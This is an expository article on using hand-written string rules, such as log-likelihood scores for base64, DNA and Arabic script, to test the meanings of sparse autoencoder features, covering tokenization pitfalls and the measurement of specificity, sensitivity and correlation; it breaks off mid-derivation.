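# Hand-written string rules as tests of sparse autoencoder features

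## What a feature is and why one would test it with a rule

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and each direction in the dictionary is called a feature. Researchers then attach meanings to features, such as "fires on Arabic script" or "fires on DNA sequences". For some of these meanings, a person can write a proxy, which is a short rule over characters that picks out the described text without using the model. They can then run the proxy over millions of tokens and measure how well it agrees with the feature. The best-known proxies come from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic.

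### Tokens and bytes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as letters or words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens beforehand. Many vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, a data-compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to text. The procedure starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair of symbols in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. If "t" followed by "h" is the most frequent pair, "th" becomes a symbol, and a later round may join "th" and "e". The final vocabulary size is the number of starting characters plus the number of merges. Common words become single tokens, while rare words are split into several.

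GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, applied the same procedure to bytes instead of characters. There are only 256 possible bytes, and any text is a sequence of them, so no text can fall outside the vocabulary. However, a token no longer has to correspond to whole characters. UTF-8, the standard text encoding, uses one to four bytes per character, with one for an unaccented Latin letter. Arabic and Hebrew letters take two bytes, and Tamil and Chinese characters take three (*Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, 2026).

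When the tokenizer's training text contains too little of a script, the bytes of its characters never merge. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes the extreme case for Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Sanskrit, in which every character becomes three tokens. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) gives a milder example, in which one widely used tokenizer splits the first letter of the *Rigveda* into a two-byte token and a one-byte token. The two-byte token does not encode any character on its own.

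The same thing happens in the Anthropic model. The Arabic letter ث reaches it as two tokens, the byte \xd8 followed by the byte \xab (each byte is written as two hexadecimal digits). Anyone who writes a rule has to deal with this, because "the character belongs to the Arabic block of Unicode" applies to characters, while a feature takes its values on tokens. The byte \xd8 is not itself a letter, though it is very probably the first half of an Arabic one. If one counted tokens naively, a feature that fires on the second half of each split letter would seem to miss much of the script.

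### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention blocks with multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP blocks process each position by itself. An MLP block consists of neurons, each of which produces one number per token. The obvious way to try to understand the block is to find out what each neuron responds to.

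Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time often fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In the small language model of Bricken and colleagues, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to only one kind of input monosemantic. When a polysemantic neuron fires, one can infer little about what the model has detected.

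The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this by training a tiny network to pass five features through two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, in directions that were no longer all at right angles, so one active feature looked like slight activity in others. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and it does little harm as long as the overlapping features seldom occur together. On this account, a polysemantic neuron is one that belongs to the combinations for many features.

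Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with a small calculation. Take a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts perfectly there and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition. So they left the model as it was and looked for a better set of units after training.

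### The sparse autoencoder

For one token, the neurons of an MLP block give a list of numbers, x. The working assumption is that this list is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is the feature's activation on this token, and b is a constant. There are more directions than neurons, so many sums would give the same x. Requiring all but a few activations to be zero makes the problem tractable. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), from a parallel project, justifies this requirement by appealing to superposition. It argues that overlapping directions help a network only if the features are sparse, so a search for sparse sums might find the directions the network uses.

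The autoencoder computes the activations in one step:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

The encoder subtracts a constant b_d (the same constant as b above), multiplies by a matrix W_e that has one row of weights for each feature, and adds an offset b_e. ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. A feature is therefore exactly zero on some tokens and positive on the others, so one can compare it with a yes-or-no rule. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero.

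Training a sparse autoencoder uses only the model's activations, with no labels and no information about how the model later uses a direction. It produces a numbered list of directions, and any meaning given to one is a hypothesis that someone forms afterwards by looking at text.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with one attention block and one MLP block of 512 neurons. They trained the transformer on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, and the autoencoders on about 8 billion lists of neuron activations. Because the transformer has only one layer, an active feature raises or lowers the score of each possible next token by an amount roughly proportional to the feature's activation, so one can read its effect from the weights. Their dictionaries range from 512 to 131,072 features, but most of the detailed work concerns one with 4,096, eight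 times the number of neurons. Of those 4,096 features, 168 never fired on 100 million tokens and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the real MLP activations, the model kept only 79% of the reduction in prediction error that the MLP block provides.

In a feature name such as A/1/3450, the letter stands for the transformer, the middle number for the autoencoder run and the last number for the feature within that run. A/0, A/1 and A/2 are dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features for the same transformer. B is a second transformer with the same design and data but a different random starting point. A/neurons/489 is an ordinary neuron in transformer A. Bricken and colleagues describe A/1/3450 as an Arabic script feature.

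### Why the strongest examples are not enough

The quick way to label a feature or neuron is to collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and look for what they have in common. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used this method on a large scale in *Softmax Linear Units*. They had replaced a transformer's activation function with the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which makes large activations suppress small ones, to try to get more monosemantic neurons. Evaluators who did not know which model a neuron came from spent one or two minutes on about 20 passages, and marked the neuron interpretable if one rule or category covered at least 80% of the strongest firings. In most of the model sizes tested, SoLU raised the share of neurons marked interpretable from roughly 35% to roughly 60%.

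The authors later added a caveat that retracts much of the result. They wrote that the strongest examples show only whether a neuron is monosemantic *when it fires strongly*, and that further experiments had made them less hopeful that this predicts its behaviour in general. Bricken and colleagues also report that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic until one examines the lower part of their activation range.

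The passages that a feature selects also cannot show the cases it misses. If a supposed Arabic feature fired only on Arabic news reports, its top 20 examples would all be in Arabic and the label would look perfect. Finding the misses requires Arabic text chosen without using the feature. Reading random samples is a slow way to get it, because Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, and a reader would go through nearly 800 tokens, on average, to find one in Arabic script.

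The SoLU paper also describes a direct precursor of one of the later test cases, a neuron in a one-layer SoLU model that appeared to fire precisely on base64, a way of writing binary data with 64 ordinary characters. Elhage and colleagues checked this label against the neuron's output weights, which favoured tokens of random mixed-case letters over English words. The weights are good evidence of how the neuron affects the model's predictions, but they do not establish how much of the base64 in the data activates the neuron, or what else activates it weakly.

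Work on image models had already shown what a more thorough check involves. Cammarata, Goh and Carter (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seem to respond to curves of a particular orientation, and separated several claims that "this neuron detects curves" can contain:

- **Causality:** the neuron responds to curves themselves and not to something that tends to accompany them.
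- **Generality:** it responds to a wide variety of curves, whatever their colour, texture or radius.
- **Purity:** it has no meaningful second function.

To test purity, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves of the wrong orientation and unrelated images. The sample covered the whole activation range. After hundreds of images he began to see afterimages and could no longer trust his judgment of faint curves. The sorting also could not measure how many curves the neuron misses. Clear curves are rare and the neuron fires weakly or not at all on most images, so a few labelling errors among those images would have swamped the result. *Curve Detectors* therefore gives no precision-recall curve, the usual plot of false alarms against misses.

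A string rule removes the labour of labelling by hand. It labels 40 million tokens as easily as 40, applies the same criterion to each, and uses no information from the model. The rule can be wrong, but it makes the same mistake on every similar token, so its mistakes are easier to find and correct than those of a tired reader.

### Five claims about a feature

For each feature they examined in detail, Bricken and colleagues tried to establish five things:

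1. **Specificity:** when the feature is on, the text usually belongs to the supposed context.
2. **Sensitivity:** when the text belongs to the context, the feature is usually on.
3. **Downstream effect:** the feature changes the model's predictions in a way that fits the label.
4. **Not a neuron:** no single neuron of the model does the same job.
5. **Universality:** the same method finds a similar feature in a different model.

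They built their proxies for the first three. They measured specificity and sensitivity by comparing the rule with the feature directly, token by token. They cared more about specificity, because it bears on polysemanticity. The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean might well be active on nearly every Korean token, so it would pass a test of sensitivity to Korean. Only a test of specificity, which counts the other tokens that activate it, would reveal the mixture.

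A rule can partly test the third claim. It can sort the model's vocabulary into tokens that are typical of the context and tokens that are not, so one can check whether the feature raises the scores of the typical ones. Whether the model's predictions on real text depend on the feature is a causal question, so Bricken and colleagues tested it by setting the feature to zero and recording how the predictions changed. The last two claims need no rule, since one can correlate the feature's activations directly with those of every neuron or of the features in B/1. A rule is still useful for showing how little of the closest neuron's activity the context accounts for.

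This kind of test requires a context that a few lines of code can recognise, and Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked features that meet this requirement. Their four contexts are Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, each of which has a characteristic set of characters. They also found features for contexts such as text about fantasy games, but saw no simple way to write a proxy for most features of that sort.

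## Writing the rule

The two scripts are the easiest of the four contexts to write a rule for, because their letters have their own Unicode blocks and rarely appear in other text. DNA sequences are harder because A, T, C and G also occur in English words and abbreviations. Base64 is harder still because its 64 characters include every unaccented letter and every digit, so a word like "the" could be part of a base64 string. A rule that checks for illegal characters, such as commas, can rule out pure base64 but can't confirm it.

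Text about fantasy games lacks even this partial test. A list of words such as "dragon", "sword" and "mana" would mark "sword" in a museum catalogue and miss "the" in a sentence about a game, though a feature for the context may well fire on that "the". Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, after writing several hundred yes-or-no tests for neurons. Some tests checked the token itself, such as whether it was all capitals or contained a digit, and others used grammatical labels from spaCy, a language-processing package. Neurons that respond to topics were "much harder to algorithmically supervise". For those, the researchers used the source labels in the Pile and topics they had labelled by hand, but many interpretable neurons still fitted no category. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion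 about Anthropic's own proxies when they moved to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They write in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the technique "does not generalize to more abstract features".

The label also has to match what the rule can detect. Persian and Urdu use Arabic script too, so a rule based on Unicode blocks can test the label "Arabic script" but not "Arabic language". A rule can cover contexts that depend on earlier text if it keeps track of previous tokens. For instance, the proxy in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) matches any token that appeared earlier in the text directly before the word "board".

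### Patterns and scores

The simplest kind of rule is a regular expression, a notation for text patterns that most programming languages support. The expression [ACGT]{12,} matches any unbroken run of 12 or more DNA letters. Anyone who knows the notation can see what the expression will match, and it requires no statistics about the data.

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) used regular expressions in this way in *Codebook Features*. They retrained language models so that certain internal activations became sums of a few vectors, called codes, from a fixed list. Each code is either on (in the sum) or off, so it can be compared directly with a yes-or-no rule. They measured each code's precision, which is how often the text matched the expression when the code was on. They compared this with the precision of the best neuron in the network, after setting the neuron's threshold so that it caught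 the same share of the matches as the code. The codes were generally more precise. Tamkin and colleagues caution that the expressions only approximate the concepts. For example, their list of countries was incomplete, so a code that fired correctly on an unlisted country would have counted as wrong.

A regular expression for a context like base64 has two further drawbacks. It needs a minimum length, and there is no obvious reason to prefer 12 characters to 8 or 20. It also uses later text, whereas the language model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. When the expression matches a run of 40 DNA letters, it marks all 40, including the first, which at that point might have been the start of an ordinary word. A feature that stays off at the first letter is therefore not necessarily wrong.

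Bricken and colleagues chose a graded score, the log-likelihood ratio:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

Here s is a stretch of text ending at the current token. P(s | context) is its probability within the context, and P(s) is its probability in the data as a whole. A positive score means the text is more probable within the context than in the data as a whole. All logarithms below are natural.

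They justify the choice with an intuition about how features affect predictions. A feature adds to the next-token scores, called logits, in proportion to its activation. Logits are the logarithms of the next-token probabilities, up to a shift that is the same for every token. Training should therefore favor features that track log-likelihoods.

A short derivation makes this more concrete. Take a next token k that occurs only in Arabic script, and suppose that its probability depends on the preceding text only through whether that text is Arabic. Then the probability of k is the probability that the text is Arabic, times the probability of k in Arabic text. Applying Bayes' rule to the first factor and taking logarithms gives

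$$\log P(k \mid s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} + \log P(\text{Arabic}) + \log P(k \mid \text{Arabic})$$

The first term on the right, the score, is the only one that depends on s. So for the best prediction, the logit of k should rise by one whenever the score rises by one. A feature whose activation is proportional to the score could produce exactly this increase, at least where the score is positive, since activations cannot be negative.

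Later theory lends this some support. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong et al., 2025) assumes that text arises from hidden discrete concepts and that a model has learned to predict the next token perfectly. Under further conditions, including that the text nearly determines the concepts behind it, the paper shows that the representation from which the model computes its logits is approximately a linear transformation of the log-probabilities of those concepts given the text. This makes logarithms the natural scale, but the transformation can mix many concepts, so the theorem does not imply that any single sparse autoencoder feature tracks a single concept.

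Patterns and scores can each produce both graded values and yes-or-no labels. In *Routing Without Embeddings*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get graded values from regular expressions by counting the matches in a document or taking their proportion. Bricken and colleagues converted scores into yes-or-no labels by cutting them at zero when they correlated the Arabic and DNA proxies with features. The graded formula still matters for these two proxies because it determines which tokens fall on each side of the cut.

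### Scoring a base64 string

To compute the score one needs estimates of both probabilities. For P(s), Bricken and colleagues multiply the frequencies of the tokens in s:

$$P(s) = \prod_{t \in s} p(t)$$

Here p(t) is the fraction of tokens in the data that are t. The formula assumes that each token is independent of its neighbours. This is false of language, but it makes the formula quick to compute.

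P(s | base64) is calculated by assuming that s is a random string. Each of the characters a–z, A–Z, 0–9, + and / has probability 1/64, and any other character has probability 10⁻¹⁰. These probabilities are multiplied over all the characters in s. Using 10⁻¹⁰ instead of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, means that one stray character lowers the score by a large but finite amount.

The table applies the formula to single tokens. The token frequencies are invented for illustration.

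| Token | Invented frequency p(t) | P(t given base64) | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "the", no space | 0.02 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | −8.6 |
| " the", with its leading space | 0.02 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | −31.6 |
| "Element" | 0.00001 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹³ | −17.6 |
| "x" | 0.001 | 0.016 | +2.7 |
| "fr" | 0.0001 | 0.00024 | +0.9 |
| "3f" | 0.000001 | 0.00024 | +5.5 |

The token "the" consists entirely of base64 characters. A random string of three base64 characters would be "the" once in 262,144 tries, but the invented data contain it once in every 50 tokens. The ratio of the first frequency to the second is about 0.0002, and its logarithm, the score, is −8.6. A random pair of base64 characters would be "3f", a typical piece of a hexadecimal number, once in 4,096 tries, but the data contain it only once in a million tokens. The ratio is 244 and the score is +5.5.

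The same calculation gives a general condition. A token of L base64 characters has probability 64⁻ᴸ under the base64 assumption, so its score is positive exactly when

$$p(t) < 64^{-L}$$

The limit for a one-character token is 1 in 64, which nearly every letter and digit will meet. It is 1 in 4,096 for two characters, 1 in 262,144 for three and about 1 in 17 million for four. When applied to single tokens, the rule therefore partly detects short, rare tokens. It marks a lone "x" in an algebra textbook, and "fr" in a web address if the token is rare enough. Bricken and colleagues use "fr" as an example of this overlap because it is both an abbreviation for French and a plausible piece of base64.

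The rule is still useful for longer strings, because byte-pair encoding turns ordinary words and common programming names into a few long tokens. Each extra character in a token lowers its base64 score by log 64, or about 4.2, which is why "Element" scores so low. But a random string breaks into many short tokens, most of which have positive scores.

Other random-looking text breaks up in the same way. The formula compares base64 with the data as a whole, not with the most similar alternative, so long hexadecimal strings also get high scores. Bricken and colleagues found that this made their base64 proxy too broad. They mention that the same method helped them with hexadecimal and binary strings, although they did not use those proxies in the study. A simple fix would be to count a string as base64 only when it scores higher as base64 than as hexadecimal. If each of the 16 lower-case hexadecimal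 digits has probability 1/16, "3f" scores +8.3 as hexadecimal and only +5.5 as base64, and every further digit widens the gap by log 4, about 1.4. Genuine base64 would usually pass, because it soon contains a character that has almost no probability under the hexadecimal proxy.

### What the numbers mean

A positive score means only that the text has made the context more probable than it was beforehand, and the context can still be improbable. Suppose that base64 makes up 0.1% of the tokens, another invented figure. A token "3f" on its own multiplies that probability by 244, to about 24%. The rule with a cut at zero would mark the token as base64, but on these numbers it would be wrong about three times out of four. The score would have to exceed about 6.2 before base64 became more likely than not.

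The formula also ignores an upper limit on the score. The full dataset includes the base64, so the true P(s) is at least P(s | base64) times the share of base64. If that share is 0.1%, no score should exceed log 1,000, or 6.9. Yet two tokens like "3f" in a row already score +11.0, which would correspond to a "probability" of about 60. The error comes from estimating P(s) as a product of token frequencies. These rare tokens tend to occur together in base64 and similar strings, so the product greatly underestimates how common such sequences are.

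A smaller mismatch biases the score in the same direction. At 1/64 per character, the probabilities of the 64 single-character tokens already sum to one, and the longer tokens add to that total, so the base64 side of the ratio is somewhat too large. The difference between a score of +30 and one of +60 therefore means little, since both show only that the string is very unlike a typical sequence of tokens.

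### How much preceding text to include

A feature's activation can depend on the tokens before the current one. An Arabic feature might fire more strongly towards the end of a long Arabic passage, where more of the preceding text indicates the script. Bricken and colleagues therefore compute the score for different stretches of text ending at the current token and keep the highest.

For base64 and DNA this maximum has a simple form. Both probabilities are products, so the score of a stretch is the sum of the scores of its tokens. If aₙ is the score of token n alone, and Mₙ is the highest score of any stretch ending there, then

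$$M_n = a_n + \max(0,\, M_{n-1})$$

The best score at each token includes the previous token's best score if that was positive, and starts over otherwise. A computer can score a whole document in one pass.

The carry-over makes the rule more robust inside a long string. A line break with an invented frequency of 1% has a base64 score of −18.4. Four tokens like "3f" before it add up to +22.0, so the total stays positive and the rule treats the line break as part of the string. The line break would end the match if it came after only one such token.

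The same property causes errors after the string ends. Twenty tokens like "3f" add up to about +110. If the next words each score −31.6, as " the" does, the total falls to about 78, 47 and 15 before it turns negative, so the rule marks three ordinary words as base64. Bricken and colleagues do not state a maximum length for the stretch. Without one, the rule will mislabel text that follows a long string. The writer of a new rule can prevent this by limiting the length or by requiring the current token to consist of legal characters. The second fix also excludes line breaks within the string, so the writer has to decide whether those count as base64.

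### DNA and the two-token minimum

The DNA proxy works the same way with a smaller alphabet of four letters, each with probability 1/4. A token of L such letters has a positive score whenever its frequency is below 4⁻ᴸ, a very lenient limit. For three letters, the limit is 1 in 64.

This is why "CAT" would pass. Its probability as random DNA is 1/64. If its frequency in the data is one in a million, the score is +9.7, and no realistic frequency would make the score negative. The same is true of "TAG", "ACT" or a single "A" at the start of a document. On single tokens, the DNA proxy only checks that every character is one of the four letters.

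Bricken and colleagues deal with this by always scoring at least two tokens together. In "(CAT scan)", for example, "CAT" is scored with the opening bracket before it. If the bracket has a frequency of 1%, its DNA score is −18.4 by itself and the pair scores −8.8, so the rule now correctly rejects "CAT". The two-token minimum would make no difference in "a CAT scan" if the tokenizer attaches the space to the word, because the space is outside the DNA alphabet and " CAT" scores about −13 by itself.

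The minimum usually makes the rule miss the first token of a real DNA sequence. Only ordinary text comes before that token, so any two-token stretch ending there includes a character that the rule treats as nearly impossible. The minimum also doesn't remove every false match. The film title "GATTACA", in capitals, uses only the four DNA letters, so the rule would accept it from its second token onwards.

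A strict alphabet also excludes some real DNA. Printed sequences often have spaces between groups of letters, and N commonly stands for an unknown base. Each such character lowers the score by about 23 points before the adjustment for the token's frequency. A long unbroken run can offset that loss, but short groups often cannot. Bricken and colleagues found that their proxy missed sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing bases.

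### Arabic and Hebrew script

For languages with their own script, assuming random letters would be unnecessary, because the characters identify the script directly. Bricken and colleagues use Bayes' rule instead:

$$P(s \mid \text{Arabic}) = \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)\; P(s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

They set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character in s belongs to a Unicode block for Arabic script, such as U+0600 to U+06FF, and to 10⁻¹⁰ if any character does not. To estimate P(Arabic), they apply the same test to a random sample of the data. When one puts this expression into the score, P(s) cancels:

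$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

The score no longer depends on token frequencies or string length, and a string of complete characters can have only two scores. P(Arabic), the share of Arabic script in the training tokens, is 0.0013, so an all-Arabic string scores log(1/0.0013), or about +6.6. Any other string of complete characters scores log(10⁻¹⁰/0.0013), or about −16.4.

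Taking the maximum over stretches changes nothing for complete characters. An Arabic token already reaches +6.6 by itself, the highest possible value. Every stretch that ends in a space contains a non-Arabic character, so the space always gets −16.4, even in the middle of an Arabic sentence. The script proxy is therefore almost exactly a yes-or-no membership test, despite its derivation. The maximum was meant to capture any increase in an Arabic feature's strength over the course of a passage, but the proxy gives the first Arabic word and the hundredth the same score.

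Intermediate values come from tokens that are only part of a character. When s is a single such token, Bricken and colleagues estimate P(Arabic | s) as the fraction of its random occurrences that belong to Arabic script. For the byte \xd8 this fraction is high, so its score is close to +6.6.

The second half is less straightforward because the byte \xab completes the Arabic letter ث after \xd8 but completes ë after \xc3. If 5% of its occurrences were Arabic (an invented figure), the byte on its own would score log(0.05/0.0013), or +3.6. In an Arabic word, the two-byte stretch forms a complete Arabic letter and correctly raises the score to +6.6. If the tokenizer also splits ë, the two-byte stretch in a French word scores −16.4, but the maximum keeps the single byte's +3.6, so the procedure, followed literally, would label part of the word as Arabic. With a cut at zero, this happens to any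 byte token whose occurrences are more than 0.13% Arabic. To avoid this, one can decode the character whenever its earlier bytes are available and use the fraction only for bytes that come first.

### Checks before looking at the feature

Most of these problems are visible from the formulas and a few test strings, so one can fix them before comparing the rule with a feature. A rule that someone adjusts after the comparison until it agrees with the feature is no longer an independent test of it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in their comparison, because they wrote expressions for codes they had already found interpretable.

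- Decide whether spaces between words of the context belong to it. Check separately for tokens that combine a leading space with a word, because a strict character test will reject the whole token.
- List the punctuation that the context really uses. Base64 often ends in one or two equals signs, for example, which are not among the 64 characters. Commas and full stops within a Hebrew sentence need an explicit decision too.
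- Test upper and lower case, with and without a leading space. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a common word such as "on" often has four different tokens for this reason, and they found neurons that respond to such variants differently.
- Print the labels for characters that the tokenizer splits into bytes. Include characters from other scripts that share a byte with the target script.
- Choose how to treat the first tokens of a run, where the preceding text gives no sign of the context. One can leave them out of the comparison or report them separately.
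- Run the rule on strings whose correct labels are certain. For base64, these could include encoded files, hexadecimal numbers, program code and ordinary English, with some prose directly after a long encoded string to check where the match ends.

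## Scoring the feature against the rule

Once a rule has labelled every token, we can score the feature by counting. The feature is on if its activation is above zero, and the proxy is on if its score is above zero, so each token falls into one of four cells. The table below shows an invented sample of one million tokens. The context makes up 0.13% of the sample, the same share as Arabic script in Bricken and colleagues' data.

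| | Proxy on | Proxy off | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Feature on | 884 hits | 207 false alarms | 1,091 |
| Feature off | 416 misses | 998,493 correct silences | 998,909 |
| Total | 1,300 | 998,700 | 1,000,000 |

The names of the confusion-matrix cells are accurate only if the string rule is right. If the rule misses a real Arabic token, the feature's correct response to that token counts as a false alarm.

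### Two meanings of "specificity"

Bricken and colleagues use specificity for the share of the feature's firings that fall in the context, and sensitivity for the share of the context on which the feature fires:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}} = \frac{884}{1{,}091} = 81\%$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}} = \frac{884}{1{,}300} = 68\%$$

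Statisticians call the first ratio precision. They reserve the word specificity for a different one, the share of tokens outside the context on which the feature is off:

$$\text{textbook specificity} = \frac{\text{correct silences}}{\text{correct silences} + \text{false alarms}} = \frac{998{,}493}{998{,}700} = 99.98\%$$

For a rare context, textbook specificity is almost useless as a test of what a feature means. A feature that never fires scores 100%, and one that mostly responds to something else can score almost as high. Suppose a second invented feature fires on 10,000 tokens of the same sample, including all 1,300 in the context. Only 13% of its firings are in the context, but it is off on 990,000 of the 998,700 tokens outside the context, so its textbook specificity is 99.1%.

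A feature is correctly silent on so many tokens that thousands of false alarms barely change its textbook specificity. With a base rate of 0.13%, even a feature that fires on every token in the context needs a textbook specificity of about 99.87% for half of its firings to be in the context. Accuracy, the share of all tokens on which feature and proxy agree, has the same weakness. It is 99.94% for the first feature and 99.13% for the second, while a feature that never fires gets 99.87%, more than the second.

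Textbook specificity has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how common the context is. Suppose the first feature runs on text with ten times as much Arabic, and still catches 68% of the context and fires on the same small fraction of everything else. It would have 8,840 hits and about 205 false alarms per million tokens, and its specificity in the sense of Bricken and colleagues would rise from 81% to 98%, though the feature would be no better than before. Specificities of this kind are therefore directly comparable only if they come from the same data, or at least from data with a similar base rate.

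The literature on neurons also uses these names differently. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) treat the neuron's activation as the truth and the explanation as a prediction of it. This swaps false alarms and misses, so their "recall" is specificity as Bricken and colleagues use it, and their "precision" is sensitivity. They acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary and that an earlier study of image models used "precision" for the ratio they call recall. Checking which total is in a reported figure's denominator is safer than relying on its name.

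Neither ratio can replace the other. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then counted how many also activated it. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automated interpretability test, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts. The original examples for these 82 features looked coherent, but the features missed much similar text.

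### Reading the activation range in bands

A single specificity figure does not distinguish weak activations of a feature from strong ones. Bricken and colleagues therefore plot a histogram of the feature's nonzero activations, coloured by the proxy's score. The height of each bar is the number of tokens in that band of activation, and the colours show how many of them are inside and outside the context, which gives the specificity of each band.

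Another invented feature illustrates why this matters. It fires on 1,000 tokens at three levels of activation:

| Activation | Tokens | In the context | Specificity of the band |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| 3 | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| 8 | 100 | 99 | 99% |
| All | 1,000 | 549 | 55% |

The overall specificity of 55% does not match that of any band. It is low because most firings are weak, and most of the weak ones are outside the context. A feature with a specificity of 55% in every band would have the same overall figure, but nearly half of its strongest firings would be responses to something else, as one would expect of a polysemantic feature. The feature in the table fires strongly almost only within the context, as does the Arabic feature of Bricken and colleagues, whose specificity rises from 25% at the lowest activations to 98% above an activation of 5.

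One response to the weak firings is to raise the threshold at which the feature counts as on. If the context contains 800 tokens in total, the results are as follows:

| Feature counts as on at | Tokens on | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| any activation above 0 | 1,000 | 55% | 69% |
| 3 or more | 400 | 92% | 46% |
| 8 or more | 100 | 99% | 12% |

Raising the threshold here increases specificity but lowers sensitivity. A report that gives a specificity of 99% at one threshold should therefore give the sensitivity at the same threshold, not the 69% sensitivity at a threshold of zero. A precision-recall curve shows this trade-off at every threshold.

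Sparse autoencoder features have a natural threshold, because their activation is exactly zero on most tokens. Many neurons lack one, so researchers often count a fixed share of the highest activations as on. This choice can limit the neuron's score. If the top 1% of tokens count as on and the context makes up 0.13% of the data, specificity cannot exceed 13%, even if the neuron ranks every token in the context above all others. Oikarinen and colleagues used a small held-out set of neurons to choose the share separately for each measure, and still had difficulty finding one value that suited all neurons.

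### Weighting tokens by activation

An alternative to choosing a threshold is to let each token count in proportion to its activation. The share of the feature's total activation that falls inside the context is

$$\frac{\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{context}} f(t)}{\sum_{t} f(t)}$$

where f(t) is the feature's activation on token t. For the three-level feature, the calculation is:

| Activation | Tokens | Total activation | In the context |
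|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 600 | 300 | 90 |
| 3 | 300 | 900 | 810 |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 792 |
| All | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,692 |

By this measure, 85% of the activation is in the context, compared with 55% of the firings. The corresponding graph is an expected-value plot, a histogram whose bars show total activation rather than token counts. The lowest band has the tallest bar in the ordinary histogram but the shortest in this one.

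The method comes from *Curve Detectors*, a study of image neurons in which Cammarata sorted images by hand. The neuron he examined fired strongly so rarely that its strong responses did not show up on a plot of probability against activation. When he multiplied the probability of each activation by the activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The rest included images in which he had probably overlooked a faint curve.

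The reason for the weighting is that larger activations affect the model more, as they do in a one-layer transformer. Bricken and colleagues say they have only heuristic arguments for deeper models. A later layer might, for example, respond only when a feature's activation passes some level, and weak activations would then matter even less than the weighting implies.

The weighting can also hide a second meaning. In the example, 420 weak firings fall outside the context and contribute 210 of the 2,000 units of activation, or about 10%. It would be reasonable to treat these tokens as noise if they were a random assortment, but if all 420 were HTTP requests, the feature would respond consistently to two unrelated things. The expected-value figure would be the same in both cases, and only reading the tokens in the lowest band can distinguish them. Misses do not enter the formula, so the figure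 is a weighted form of specificity and does not measure sensitivity.

### Correlation as a joint measure

Bricken and colleagues combine specificity and sensitivity in one number, the Pearson correlation between the feature's activation and the proxy. It ranges from −1 to 1, and is 1 only if the activation is an increasing linear function of the proxy. For the Arabic feature, they computed the correlation over 40 million tokens, with the proxy thresholded at zero. Without such a threshold, nearly meaningless differences between very high base64 scores, for example, would strongly influence the correlation.

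If the feature is also reduced to on and off, the correlation depends only on the four cells of the table. Write H for hits, F for false alarms, M for misses and S for correct silences. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) gives the formula, which statisticians know as the phi coefficient or the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$r = \frac{HS - FM}{\sqrt{(H+F)(H+M)(S+F)(S+M)}}$$

In a rare context, S is far larger than the other three numbers. Dividing the top and bottom by S gives

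$$r = \frac{H - FM/S}{\sqrt{(H+F)(H+M)(1+F/S)(1+M/S)}}$$

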